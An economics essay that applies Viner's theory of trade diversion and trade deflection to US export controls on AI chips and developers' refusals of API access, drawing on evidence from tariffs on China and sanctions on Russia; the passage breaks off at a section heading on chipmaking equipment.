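# Trade Diversion as a Model of How Restrictions on AI Chips and Models Shift Demand

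## Trade diversion, trade deflection and what changes when the barrier is an export ban

Trade diversion happens when buyers switch from the best supplier to a costlier or worse one because a tax or ban falls only on the best one. Economists developed the idea in the 1950s to assess customs unions, groups of countries that drop tariffs among themselves and share a tariff against everyone else. The same reasoning applies to any barrier that treats suppliers unequally, including restrictions on artificial intelligence. Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and some AI developers refuse to serve customers in certain countries. A buyer who meets such a barrier can look for a way around it or for a substitute.

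### Viner's argument

The economist Jacob Viner showed in *The Customs Union Issue* (1950) that a country can harm itself by cutting tariffs for only one supplier.

An importing country, A, can buy a good from country B at 100 a unit or from country C at 110, and it charges a 20% tariff on both. Inside A, B's good costs 120 and C's costs 132, so A buys from B. Then A signs an agreement with C and drops the tariff on C's goods only. C's good now costs 110 and B's still costs 120, so A buys from C instead.

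The buyer saves 10 on each unit, but A's government loses the 20 it used to collect. The country is therefore 10 a unit worse off, which is the gap between C's price and B's. A now pays foreigners 110 for each unit. Before the agreement it paid them 100, and the other 20 went from the buyer to A's government.

C need not gain much from this. If the good costs C's producers 110 to make, they earn no profit on it, and the workers and machines they use are taken from other work. B's producers sell elsewhere or make something else. The world is then poorer by 10 a unit, because the good now takes 110 worth of resources to make instead of 100. Viner wrote that such a switch "is beneficial only to the supplying member", which fits a case where C's producers profit from the extra sales. In his survey *Preferential Trade Liberalization*, the trade economist Arvind Panagariya takes this as evidence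 that Viner was not thinking only of constant costs.

The same agreement can also do good. Suppose A has an industry that makes the good at 115. With the 20% tariff in place, that industry undersells both foreign suppliers, and A imports nothing. Once C's goods come in free of the tariff, A buys at 110 and saves 5 a unit, and its government loses no revenue because it was collecting none. Economists call it trade creation when cheaper imports replace more expensive domestic production. Buying from B at 100 would have been cheaper still, but Viner counted the move to C as "at least a step in the right direction".

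A real agreement covers thousands of goods and will usually create trade in some and divert it in others. James Meade pointed out in 1955 that whether the country comes out ahead depends on the saving or extra cost per unit as well as the number of units. For example, a loss of 10 on each of 1,000 diverted units outweighs a gain of 5 on each of 1,500 created units. For manufactures in the early European Community, the volume of trade created, at least, was much larger than the volume diverted. The textbook chapter *Preferential Arrangements and Regional Issues in Trade Policy* gives Mordechai Kreinin's estimate that $8.4 billion of trade had been created by 1969–70 and $1.1 billion diverted, based on shifts in where each member got its manufactures.

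Diversion can even leave the importing country better off, a correction that Panagariya credits to the economists Gehrels and Lipsey. The price to buyers falls after the switch, so they may buy more. Suppose A bought 1,000 units at 120 and now buys 1,200 at 110. The extra 200 units are worth, on average, 5 more to their buyers than they cost, a gain of 1,000, but A loses 10,000 on the original units. If C's price is 102 instead of 110, the loss on the original units shrinks to 2,000. The price to buyers falls by 18, purchases rise by 360 if demand responds in the same way as before, and the gain on those extra units is 3,240. A is ahead by 1,240 even though every unit now comes from the higher-cost supplier. The result therefore depends heavily on how far the second-best supplier lags behind the best, and the same will be true of chips.

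The outcome also depends on how much the second-best supplier can deliver. Suppose C can send only 400 of the 1,000 units that A wants. The other 600 still come from B and still carry the tariff, so the price in A stays at 120. C's sellers pay no tariff but charge 120 as well, so buyers save nothing. A's government loses 20 on each of the 400 units, or 8,000 in all. Half of that covers C's higher production costs, and half goes to C's sellers as profit. Panagariya calls this a revenue transfer. It is a general feature of barriers that only some of the supply can avoid, because the most expensive source still in use sets the price and whoever controls a cheaper route keeps the difference.

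The arithmetic so far assumes the good is homogeneous, meaning that units from different makers are interchangeable and buyers care only about price. If one supplier is a penny cheaper, buyers purchase everything from it. For most real goods, buyers have preferences between suppliers, and economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how strongly buyers switch between two suppliers when the relative price changes. AI chips and models are far from interchangeable, so any version of the trade diversion model that fits them must somehow put a price on differences in quality.

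### The same good by another route

Everyday talk of "diversion through third markets" covers two responses that trade theory separates. In Viner's trade diversion, the buyer gets a different supplier's good. In trade deflection, the buyer gets the same good from the same supplier, through a country that faces a lower barrier. A chip that reaches a forbidden buyer through a neighbouring country is therefore deflection, though export officials commonly call it diversion.

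The problem arises in free trade areas, where members drop the tariffs between them but each keeps its own tariff against outsiders. Suppose A and C form one, and this time C makes none of the good itself. A charges 20% on B's goods and C charges 5%. B's good costs 120 in A if bought directly. An importer can instead land it in C for 105, spend 5 on shipping it across the border, and sell it in A for 110. A's buyers save 10 a unit and A's government loses 20, so A is again 10 worse off. Of that 10, C's government collects 5 in tariffs and the other 5 is wasted on the extra shipping.

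The World Bank concludes in *Regional Integration and Development* that if nothing stops the practice, every member's effective tariff falls to the lowest tariff in the area plus the cost of the detour. Buyers in A will still pay 110 whether A sets its tariff at 20% or 50%.

Whether anyone bothers depends on the gap. Felbermayr, Teti and Yalcin (2018), in *On the Profitability of Trade Deflection*, state the condition: the proportional saving in tariffs must exceed the proportional increase in transport costs. In the example the tariff factor falls from 1.20 to 1.05, a difference of 14.3% measured against the lower one, while the extra journey adds 4.8%. Deflection pays until shipping across the border costs 15. They then checked the condition against tariffs and estimated transport costs for 125 countries and more than 4,000 products, and found deflection unprofitable for 86% of world trade.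 Countries at similar levels of development set similar tariffs, and most tariffs are low anyway, so there is seldom enough to save. (They also warn that some economists use "trade deflection" for something else, a country's exports moving to new markets after one market closes to them.)

This result is reassuring about tariffs but much less so about bans. If one country may not buy a chip at any price and its neighbour may buy it freely, the difference in trade policy between them is about as large as it can be.

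### Rules of origin, and what they fail to stop

Free trade areas deal with deflection through rules of origin. *Rules of Origin*, a chapter by Japan's trade ministry (METI), describes these as rules for determining the "nationality" of goods. To bring a good from C into A duty-free, the importer must prove that it was made in C, or at least had enough of its value added there. A good from B that was only unloaded and reloaded in C doesn't qualify, so the importer pays A's 20% tariff.

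A customs union doesn't need the test, at least for tariffs. Its members all charge the same tariff on outsiders' goods, so an exporter gains nothing by entering through one member instead of another. According to the World Bank, the members must also agree on all other import restrictions before they can do without the test. For its first thirty years, the European Community let members keep their own quotas on some outside goods, including clothing and steel, and members kept using controls at internal borders to stop those goods from coming in through other members.

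Origin rules also impose compliance costs, which studies collected by Felbermayr and colleagues put at 3% to 15% of the final price. The threshold is hard to set, too. According to Haaland and Wooton (2021), in *Divergent Integration*, a low threshold lets outsiders' goods pass with only token local work, while a high one forces manufacturers to buy more expensive parts from inside the area to qualify.

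The World Bank illustrates the high threshold with tomato ketchup. In 1992, Chile and Mexico each supplied roughly two-fifths of US tomato paste imports. Ketchup made from Chilean paste moved duty-free between Canada and the United States under their trade agreement at the time. The North American Free Trade Agreement, which added Mexico, allowed ketchup to move duty-free only if the paste also came from a member country. Chile's share of US paste imports then fell to 5%, and Mexico's rose to 75%. The rule's stated purpose was to stop trade deflection, but it caused trade diversion. Similarly, when a government closes a smuggling route for chips, buyers can turn to another maker.

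Origin rules also don't stop every kind of deflection. Umemoto (2001), in *Rules of Origin as Strategic Commercial Instruments in a Free Trade Area*, credits Hirofumi Shibata with identifying the deflection problem in a 1967 essay. Later literature describes indirect deflection, which breaks no origin rule. Suppose C does have a small industry, which makes 1,000 units a year at 105 and sells them at home, where B's good also costs 105 after C's tariff. When the free trade area begins, C's producers send all 1,000 units to A, where the price is 120, and C's consumers buy 1,000 units from B instead. Every unit sent from C to A was made in C and has the papers to prove it. Yet B now sells 1,000 more units to C and 1,000 fewer to A, and A loses the tariff revenue it used to collect on those units.

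How far this undermines A's tariff depends on C's capacity. According to the World Bank, if C can meet all of A's import demand from its own production, A's higher tariff becomes ineffective. If it cannot, A still buys its last units from B at 120, so the price stays at 120 and C's producers keep most of the difference, gaining 10 a unit in this example after shipping. When the World Bank wrote, economists had not measured indirect deflection inside free trade areas. It does cite a 1988 study of textiles in which trade deflected through the European Community weakened, and perhaps cancelled, new American import barriers.

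The low-tariff country profits from this. Umemoto summarises an older prediction, which did not come true, that members of a free trade area would undercut one another's tariffs to win the revenue until every tariff reached zero. Governments kept signing free trade agreements, and competition for revenue seems to have played little part in their decisions. The incentive still exists, however, and a third country that earns money as an intermediary between a restricted seller and a buyer has a reason not to check the paperwork too closely.

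### What an AI restriction withholds

A government or a company that wants to restrict AI can withhold several different things.

The chip is the most tangible of these. Training a large AI model and running it for users takes an enormous number of calculations, and developers do most of them on specialised chips, above all those of the American company Nvidia. Compute is the usual word for the processing capacity these chips supply. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity. A thousand chips half as fast as an H100 come to 500 H100e.

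A customer can get compute without owning or importing chips, by renting chips in somebody else's data centre by the hour and using them over a network. This is called remote access, and every cloud computing company sells it.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, and the developer has no practical way to get that copy back. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request in an agreed format, and the developer's computers run the model and send back the answer. The developer can end API access at any time by closing the customer's account.

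Export controls are rules that forbid sending an item or service to certain places or users, or for certain uses, without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on chips. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a listed destination applies to the bureau for a licence, which the bureau may grant, refuse or issue with conditions such as quantity limits or customer checks. The rules still apply after the first sale, so a dealer in a third country generally needs American permission to resell the chip to a restricted buyer.

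That makes enforcement harder than it is for rules of origin. Customs officers enforcing an origin rule have to establish where a good was made, which is already settled when it reaches them, whereas officials enforcing an export control have to know where a chip will end up, perhaps years and several owners later. Indirect deflection also has a counterpart under export controls. A data-centre company in a third country could lease its existing machines to a restricted customer, then buy new chips under a valid licence for its own work. The restricted customer would get compute even though every new chip went where the licence allowed.

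### Turning the model round

With the same three countries, the barrier can instead come from the seller's side. B makes the best chip and sells it at 100, but B's government forbids sales to A. B is now the restricting party and A is the target. C is a third market, meaning a country or firm that is neither, and A can still buy from it or through it.

A's buyers can get B's chip through C, using a middleman and false papers and running some risk of losing the shipment. Suppose this costs 140 in all. They can also buy C's own chip for 80, but it does half the work, so they need two, and the quality-adjusted cost, the cost of getting the same work done, is 160. (A fuller sum would add the electricity for the second chip and the labour of rewriting software.) They buy B's chip through C because it costs less.

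The ban has therefore done to them what a 40% tariff would have done. That figure is its tariff equivalent, the tax rate that would cut trade as much as the ban does. With P for the price before the ban, R for the cost of rerouting and S for the quality-adjusted cost of the substitute:

tariff equivalent = (the lower of R and S) ÷ P − 1

In practice, the tariff equivalent of an export ban cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest way around it, even though a ban is formally an infinite tariff. For the same reason, A's 20% tariff could not keep the price above 110 when goods came in through C.

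Suppose B's government tightens enforcement, which raises the cost of rerouting to 170. Buyers in A switch to C's chip at 160, and the tariff equivalent rises from 40% to 60%. The government has added 30 to the cost of rerouting and 20 to what buyers pay. If it then raises the cost of rerouting to 200 or 300, buyers still pay 160.

A rerouting cost of 140 could arise if officials seize one shipment in five. A smuggler must then buy 1.25 chips for each one delivered, which costs 125, and fees and bribes might add 15. Seizing a little over one shipment in three would raise the total to 170. But the target switches to the substitute at 160, which is the cost of smuggling when officials seize about 31% of shipments. Beyond that point, more inspectors may well stop more smuggling, but they no longer make computing more expensive for the target.

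Tighter enforcement also changes who earns the money. At 140 the buyer still gets B's chip, and B's chipmaker, knowingly or not, still makes a sale at 100. The other 40 goes to middlemen or is lost. At 160 the buyer switches to C's chip, and the whole sum goes to C's chipmaker. Deflection has become diversion, and B's government has driven its own industry's customers to a rival, who may spend the income on a better chip. If that lowers the quality-adjusted cost of the substitute to 130, the ban can no longer raise the buyer's cost above 130.

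Under a tariff, the importing country's treasury would have collected part of the extra cost, but under an export ban no treasury does. Viner treated the extra cost as the harm done by a badly designed trade agreement, whereas a government that bans exports to a rival usually intends to impose it. Diversion is a problem for that government because it makes the cost to the target smaller than intended.

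The ceiling holds only where the cheapest alternative can supply everything the buyers want. Smuggling networks and rival chipmakers both have limited capacity. If A wants 1,000 chips and smugglers can bring in 300 at a cost of 140 each, the remaining demand goes to the substitute at 160, and the smugglers will charge close to 160 too. The extra 20 or so per chip is the same kind of revenue transfer as before, except that it goes to smugglers instead of C's favoured exporter. If the substitute also runs short, the price can rise above 160 until some buyers give up.

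B's government can raise the ceiling by persuading C to adopt the same ban on C's own chips and on the transit trade. A shared ban is the closest export-control equivalent of a common external tariff, and it raises both R and S. Hausmann, Schetter and Yıldırım, in *On the Design of Effective Sanctions*, examined bans on exports to Russia across about 5,000 products. They found that the cost to Russia rises more than proportionally, by a wide margin, as the sanctioning countries' share of the market grows. Extending a ban from half of the suppliers to three-quarters adds less to that cost than extending it from three-quarters to all of them. By this reasoning, a country with a near-monopoly on the best chip is in a strong position, but only while other suppliers' chips remain poor substitutes.

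### Four responses, and how much they recover

Buyers of AI chips have more choices than the two in the example. They can reroute shipments, which is deflection. They can rent remote access to chips that stay in a third country. They can switch supplier, which is diversion in Viner's sense. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found this response in chipmaking equipment, where exports from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose after the United States restricted sales to China. Buyers can also do without the restricted chips by training smaller models, keeping old chips in service or dropping a project.

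Which of these a buyer chooses follows from the costs, together with what the work is worth. Some invented figures, again for a chip that cost 100 before the ban:

| Cost to reroute | Cost to rent | Cost to switch | Worth to the buyer | Response | Tariff equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | not available | 160 | 200 | reroute | 40% |
| 170 | not available | 160 | 200 | switch supplier | 60% |
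| 170 | 150 | 160 | 200 | rent | 50% |
| 170 | 150 | 160 | 130 | do without | 30% or more |

Renting has no real counterpart in the theory of customs unions, where buyers have to take delivery of goods such as steel or ketchup. The target can use chips in a data centre abroad without importing them, and a licence rule written for shipments may not cover this. In the last row, the buyer gives up work worth 30 more than it cost, and any tariff above 30% would have had the same result.

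Different buyers in the same country will fall in different rows. A military laboratory may pay almost anything for a few hundred chips, while a company that sells a cheap chatbot stops buying early as prices rise. A ban can therefore fail to stop the buyers it was mainly meant to stop and still cut the country's total purchases substantially.

The tariff equivalent measures price. A restricting government usually cares at least as much about quantity, and for that the useful measure is the leakage rate, the share of the supply a restriction withholds that the target recovers by other routes:

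leakage rate = (supply rerouted + supply rented + supply from substitutes) ÷ supply withheld

All the terms must be in the same unit, such as H100 equivalents (H100e). Suppose a ban withholds 1,000 H100s that firms in the target country would have bought. The firms smuggle in 200, rent the equivalent of 150 abroad, and buy 400 domestic chips, each half as powerful as an H100, which adds 200 H100e. They recover 550 H100e in total, so the leakage rate is 55%, and they do without the other 45%.

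Any leakage rate for AI chips is an estimate that rests partly on a guess about what would have happened without the ban. If the firms would have bought half of those 400 home-made chips anyway, only the other half counts as recovered supply, and the leakage rate falls to 45%. The denominator is just as uncertain, because nobody observes the orders that a ban prevented. Smuggling also goes unreported.

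A ban's effect on price is only loosely connected to its effect on quantity, because some buyers can increase their spending. Before the ban, a firm with a fixed budget of 100,000 could buy 1,000 chips at 100 each. Under the ban, it can buy about 714 chips at 140 each, or 625 pairs of inferior chips at 160 a pair, with each pair doing the work of one chip. Tariff equivalents of 40% and 60% therefore correspond to leakage rates of 71% and 62.5% for this firm. A firm backed by a rich government might buy the equivalent of all 1,000 chips at either price. Its leakage rate would be 100%, and the ban would raise its spending by 40% or 60% without reducing its compute.

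### When the restricting party is a company

This reasoning also applies when the restricting party is not a state. A developer that sells API access can refuse customers in a given country, or forbid certain uses in its terms of service, without being legally required to. The refused customer then faces a barrier on one supplier and none on the others, as in the situation Viner described. A government can also act through a developer by ordering it to close off a model, and can itself be restricted when a developer refuses to let it use a model for some purpose.

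Customers refused API access can respond in the same ways, with some changes. They can reroute by reaching the same model through an account in a permitted country, or through a reseller who passes the requests along. Rerouting is much the same as renting here, since API access is already a kind of rental. They can also switch supplier by going to another developer or downloading an open-weight model. The download is free, so the customer bears only the expense of the compute to run it and any loss from using a weaker model. Together, these are the most a customer can lose from being refused API access.

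A smuggled chip keeps working for years, but a developer can shut down a reseller's account once it finds the account, and the customer has to find a new way in each time. This gives the developer an advantage over a government that controls chips. However, a developer controls only its own products and can't stop competitors from serving the customers it turns away. A government can at least try to hold every chipmaker in its jurisdiction, and its allies' chipmakers, to the same rule.

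## Rerouted goods under US tariffs on China and sanctions on Russia

The best measurements of rerouting come from ordinary goods, which leave a customs record at most of the borders they cross. From 2018 the United States put extra tariffs on Chinese goods, and by the end of 2019 these covered about $350 billion of imports. Some of the goods then reached American buyers through Vietnam. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union and its allies banned exports of many products to Russia, and some of those products arrived through Russia's neighbours. The sanctions resemble chip controls more closely than the tariffs do, because they too stop sellers from supplying a country at any price. The tariffs are useful mainly because they show how hard it is to tell rerouting from honest trade.

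### Relabelled goods and new factories in Vietnam

Felbermayr, Teti and Yalcin found that rerouting goods through a third country to avoid tariffs is seldom profitable, but they used tariffs from before the trade war. An extra 25% tariff that applies only to Chinese goods makes it profitable to pass them off as Vietnamese, unless the detour costs about as much as the tariff.

Vietnam's exports to the United States rose from $49.1 billion in 2018 to $101.9 billion in 2021, and its imports from China also rose. Relabelling Chinese goods as Vietnamese would produce this pattern, but so would factories moving to Vietnam and still buying parts from China. In *Exports in Disguise?*, Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues tried to distinguish the two using records of nearly every shipment into and out of Vietnam. Each record gives a value, a detailed product code and the Vietnamese firm's tax number.

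They look for the same product imported from China and exported to the United States within one quarter, and take the smaller of the two values as the most that could have been rerouted. If a province imports $30 million of one type of pump from China and exports $100 million of it to the United States, they count $30 million. A factory that imports pump parts and exports finished pumps adds nothing to the count, because parts and pumps have different product codes.

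The answer depends heavily on whether the product has to enter and leave through the same firm, the same province or merely the same country:

| Product enters and leaves through the same | Share of Vietnam's exports to the US, 2018 | Share in 2021 | Share of export growth, 2018–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| country | 15.1% | 18.2% | 21.1% |
| province | 5.8% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| firm | 1.4% | 1.8% | about 2% |

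The country-level figure is too high because it counts unrelated imports and exports of the same product as rerouting. In 2021, for example, clothing makers in two Vietnamese provinces imported combed wool yarn from China, while a Swiss-owned factory in a third province supplied most of the yarn that Vietnam sold to the United States. The firm-level figure is probably too low, because relabelling often involves several companies. In 2021, American customs officers found that a cabinet importer had evaded tariffs with the help of a network of suppliers, all in Long An province.

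Iyoha and colleagues therefore prefer the province figure, although it has errors in both directions. It misses rerouted goods that are sold from one province to another, and it wrongly counts as rerouting the case where a province imports Chinese pumps for its own farmers while a local factory exports identical ones. Broad product codes also inflate the figure. With four-digit codes instead of eight-digit ones, a refrigerator maker that imports Chinese condensers and exports display cabinets looks like a relabeller.

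Some of this trade existed before the tariffs, so Iyoha and colleagues isolated the tariffs' effect by comparing goods from China with the same goods from other countries, before and after each tariff announcement. The average tariff increase of 12.5 percentage points raised the rerouted share by 1.74 points, or 14% of its 2018 level. Firms that first appeared in 2018 or later account for nearly all of the rise, and firms with Chinese or Hong Kong owners account for more than half. The rise began three to seven quarters after an announcement and peaked after the eleventh. Rerouting was also more common in capital-intensive industries, where it is cheaper than moving a factory.

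Even so, most of Vietnam's export growth came from real production. Value added in Vietnam accounts for 39.8% of the growth, and inputs imported from countries other than China account for 31%. Chinese parts and materials in Vietnamese products account for another 20.4%, more than twice the rerouted share. American buyers who switched to Vietnamese suppliers were often still buying Chinese components, which was legal.

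Customs data record a relabelled Chinese good as Vietnamese, so deflection looks like trade diversion and inflates estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers change suppliers. The modest estimate also fits the price data. Several studies found that the prices Americans paid for Chinese goods rose by almost the full amount of the tariffs, which would be surprising if everyone could have avoided them cheaply by rerouting goods.

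### Other winners, and the tariffs of 2025

Many countries besides Vietnam gained. *The US-China Trade War and Global Reallocations* (Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) found that many "bystander" countries sold more of the taxed products even to markets outside the United States and China. If these countries had only diverted a fixed output to American buyers, their sales elsewhere should have fallen. The NBER, which issued the study as a working paper, puts the resulting increase in global trade at 3% in *How the US-China Trade War Affected the Rest of the World* (2022).

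Countries' existing specialisations explain little of who gained. The countries that gained more tended to make goods that could replace Chinese or American ones, at a cost per unit that fell as they made more. A factory that expands to serve American buyers can then undercut its rivals in other markets too. Countries whose exports complement Chinese or American goods gained less. In Viner's numerical example, the second-best supplier's cost stays at 110, whereas here the tariff may help to lower it.

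Exporters facing a tariff can also look for other customers. Chad Bown and Meredith Crowley measured this in a 2007 article on Japanese exports and American anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that a government judges foreign firms to be selling too cheaply. The average duty on a Japanese product raised Japan's exports of it to the average third country by 5% to 7%. When America imposed the duty on a third country instead, Japan's exports of that product to the country fell by 5% to 19%, which suggests that the country's producers sold more of their goods at home and displaced imports.

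The United States raised its tariffs again in 2025, this time on most of its trading partners. Average duties rose from 2.4% to 9.6%, the highest level in eighty years, according to Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*. China's exports to the United States fell sharply while its exports to the rest of the world grew. Le Roux and Spital (2026), in *Global trade redirection*, a study for the European Central Bank, found that the tariffs had pushed only limited trade into other markets, in a narrow set of products. The growth elsewhere was spread widely and probably has other causes. The data were early, however. American importers had stocked up before the tariffs took effect, and shipping delays make the timing harder to judge.

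NBER's *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains* reports that China's share of American imports had fallen by more than 12 percentage points by August 2025. Alfaro and Chor (2025), in *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade*, conclude that American sourcing from China has returned to its level when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Both findings rely on the declared origin of goods, so part of the fall is Chinese goods relabelled as coming from other countries.

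Nobody knows how large that part is. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) collects five estimates of the goods exposed to illegal rerouting, ranging from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year. Goldman Sachs produced the lowest by isolating rerouting from other trade. The highest, from the data company Altana, is a broad upper bound on exposure, so the range reflects differences in definition as well as measurement, much as in Vietnam. The report argues for stricter enforcement, which gives the White House a reason to favor large numbers, but it concedes that the estimates are not comparable and that it is too early to judge the net effect of the 2025 measures. According to customs figures in the report, shipments with discrepancies rose from 93,744 to 323,677 between equal periods before and after President Trump's return to office. Either more evasion or more inspections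 could explain the increase.

### Goods that never arrived in Armenia

Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods move between the four with few checks. European exports to the three rose steeply in 2022, as exports to Russia collapsed. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) tests whether the extra goods were going to Russia.

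A simple before-and-after comparison would not show whether goods were being rerouted, because the war changed much else in the region. They made three comparisons at once: exports to these countries against exports to the rest of the world, the months before the sanctions against the months after, and sanctioned products against other products. Exports of sanctioned goods to these countries rose by roughly 25% to 45% relative to the rest, depending on the type of good. Higher incomes in Kazakhstan or a general rise in European exports would not explain that difference. Trade in sanctioned goods from the three countries to Russia more than tripled relative to trade in other goods.

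The more striking evidence comes from mirror statistics. Every international shipment should appear twice in official records, as an export from one country and an import into another, and economists compare the two entries to find rerouted trade. The entries seldom match exactly. Import values include freight and insurance, customs officers watch imports more closely because they collect taxes on them, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January. Economists therefore look for a sudden change in the ratio between the two entries.

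From 2017 to 2021, Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic recorded imports of certain vehicle parts worth 89% to 110% of what the European Union and Britain recorded sending them. In 2022 the figure fell to 30%. For one group of engine parts, it fell from 95% to 17% in a year. Across all products, more than $2 billion of recorded exports to the three countries did not appear in their import records in 2022, and the same was true in 2023.

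The likely explanation is that a lorry driving from Germany to the Kyrgyz Republic, with papers that name a Kyrgyz buyer, can unload while crossing Russia. About half of the extra trade seems to have gone this way, which saved the smugglers the cost of hauling goods to Central Asia and back. For neutral neighbours outside the customs union, the gap was roughly a tenth as large, plausibly because officials at those borders record whether goods leave Russia.

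Mirror statistics miss goods that enter Armenia's import records and then go on to Russia, as well as goods smuggled out of Europe without an export declaration. A missing shipment also does not prove a violation, because the product codes are broader than the bans. For instance, the EU sanctioned champagne but not prosecco, and both fall under the same code.

The three countries replaced less than 10% of the direct trade in sanctioned goods that Russia lost from the European Union and Britain, but the share varied widely by product. For more than 450 product codes, the extra exports came to over half of the lost direct trade. The share was well over 100% for portable computers, about 60% for printers, and 45% for cars with large engines.

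Other estimates are much higher. Brookings' *China's transshipment of goods to the US* cites German export data as evidence that rerouting fully made up for the fall in direct exports to Russia. Brookings' case rests largely on the size of the surge, which is too big for local demand to explain. Its *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* describes the evidence as circumstantial. Differences in coverage may explain part of the disagreement, since goods also reached Russia through Turkey, Hong Kong and elsewhere. But Russia's import records cover those routes and do not show full replacement either.

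### What Russian buyers bought, and what they paid

Those records come from *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024), which uses individual Russian customs entries that include the trademark. The trademark matters because many Western products are made in China. Without it, an entry for a phone made in China could be either deflection, where a Hong Kong trader reroutes an American brand, or diversion, where a Russian shop orders a Huawei phone instead.

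By 2023, rerouting through traders in neutral countries had replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in Western-branded industrial and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military applications). Switching to brands from neutral countries replaced a further 23% for dual-use goods and 39% for industrial goods. The leakage rate was therefore about 60% for industrial goods and a little over 40% for dual-use goods. These rates are shares of value, and prices had risen, so the share of quantity replaced was lower. At prices 25% higher, a fifth of the old value buys only 16% of the old quantity.

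Consumer electronics leaked into Russia much more. Before 2022, a trading company in Ireland handled virtually all Russian imports of one major American brand, although the products were made in China, India and Vietnam. Those sales almost disappeared after March 2022, and traders in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and other neutral places took over. Their sales rose to about the level of Russia's total imports of the brand before the invasion. The range shrank from around 60 types of product to about 10, chiefly phones, computers and accessories, then recovered to more than 40 by the end of the year.

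Rerouting raised prices for Russian buyers. The price of Western-branded goods rose by about 25 percentage points more than that of comparable goods under neutral brands, with larger increases for dual-use technology.

A tariff equivalent of 25% is at the bottom of the 25% to 45% range of tariff gaps that the White House uses to illustrate lost revenue. A total ban on sales therefore raised the price of the goods that got through by no more than a fairly ordinary trade-war tariff would have.

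Most of the mark-up seems to arise after the goods leave Europe. *Lost in transit* shows that the average price of European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose by only about 3%, while the price of those countries' own exports to Russia rose by around 70%. Part of that 70% increase reflects a shift towards more expensive products, and the rest covered costs and middlemen's margins. Sellers of substitutes also gained. China raised its prices for dual-use and industrial goods sold to Russia by an extra 10% to 15%, as expected when buyers have lost their best alternative.

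Monopoly does not explain the premium on Western brands. Before the war, a single distributor often imported a given brand, but many new firms began importing after the war started. Competition among smugglers probably kept the premium down.

Some Western firms left Russia altogether, while others kept doing as much business there as the law allowed. *Decision to leave* reports that imports fell most for brands whose owners had withdrawn, but neutral traders' share of the remaining imports also rose more for those brands, by 44 percentage points compared with 21 for brands whose owners were stalling. Companies that refused to sell therefore cut supply beyond what the law required, but rerouting undid part of the cut.

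### Pressure on the middlemen

Sanctioning governments responded by trying to close this route. The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and extended the ban to industrial goods in June. The threat of secondary sanctions, which punish firms in third countries for trading with the target, also grew. The extra flow of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours began to shrink in March 2023 but was still substantial at the end of the year.

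The effects of the transit ban and the threat of secondary sanctions are hard to separate. In 2023, disappearances in transit fell for dual-use goods, relative to other goods, but not for industrial or luxury goods. A general fear of secondary sanctions should have reduced disappearances in all three categories, so the transit ban probably caused part of the decline.

Banks offer better evidence that fear of punishment limits rerouting. Exporters of some products usually insist on a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the shipping documents are in order, and the banks on both sides must check who their customers are. Rerouting grew much less for these products. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that firms in neutral countries complied more if they sold more to the sanctioning countries, and so had more to lose. Domestic firms in the neutral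 countries as a whole still increased their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia.

The route stayed open despite the pressure. IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* describes how flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose again in 2025, with Western-made microchips among the goods entering as civilian imports. The intermediary countries have a large economic stake in this trade. In 2022, the additional Western exports passing through Armenia and Kyrgyzstan were equivalent to 8% to 11% of their GDP.

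### Which goods reroute, how fast and at what premium

Whether a restricted good reroutes depends largely on whether the buyer has an acceptable substitute. Russian industry could buy Chinese machinery, and did so more often than it smuggled Western machinery. Some luxury goods were rerouted, and imports of neutral brands did not rise, since China and other emerging economies were less able to supply such goods under their own brands. Rerouting is also more likely when production is hard to move, as in Vietnam, and when traders can buy the product without a bank's help. Advanced AI chips have few close substitutes and come from some of the most expensive factories in the world, so on these grounds they should reroute readily. However, a large order of AI chips is unusual enough for the seller to ask questions, unlike an order of laptops, which shops everywhere sell.

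Bans produce new routes faster than tariffs do. Traders needed two to four months to set up routes into Russia, although the neutral traders' share of Western brands kept growing until mid-2023. In Vietnam, the response to tariffs took at least three quarters to appear. Buyers can keep paying a tariff while they look for something better, but a ban leaves them with no legal direct supply. If a government waits a year for trade data before closing a loophole, the rerouting business will usually be well established by then.

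The premium of about 25% is probably a low estimate for a closely guarded product. It comes from goods that thousands of dealers could buy in dozens of countries, and the cost should be higher where there are few authorised sellers and each knows its customers. An average leakage rate is also a poor guide to the rate for a particular good. The three neighbours replaced less than a tenth of the lost trade overall, but a much larger share of the lost trade in laptops.

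## How Chinese buyers of chipmaking equipment turned to European and Japanese suppliers

Chip factories use specialised machines to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light (lithography), deposit and etch thin films, clean the wafers and inspect the result. American, Japanese and European firms lead the market for these machines, and China still relies heavily on imports. When the United States restricted sales of this equipment to China in October 2022, Chinese chipmakers could turn to other foreign suppliers, as buyers do in Viner's model. Bonnet and colleagues, economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, looked for this shift in trade statistics.

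### Comparing products, destinations and dates

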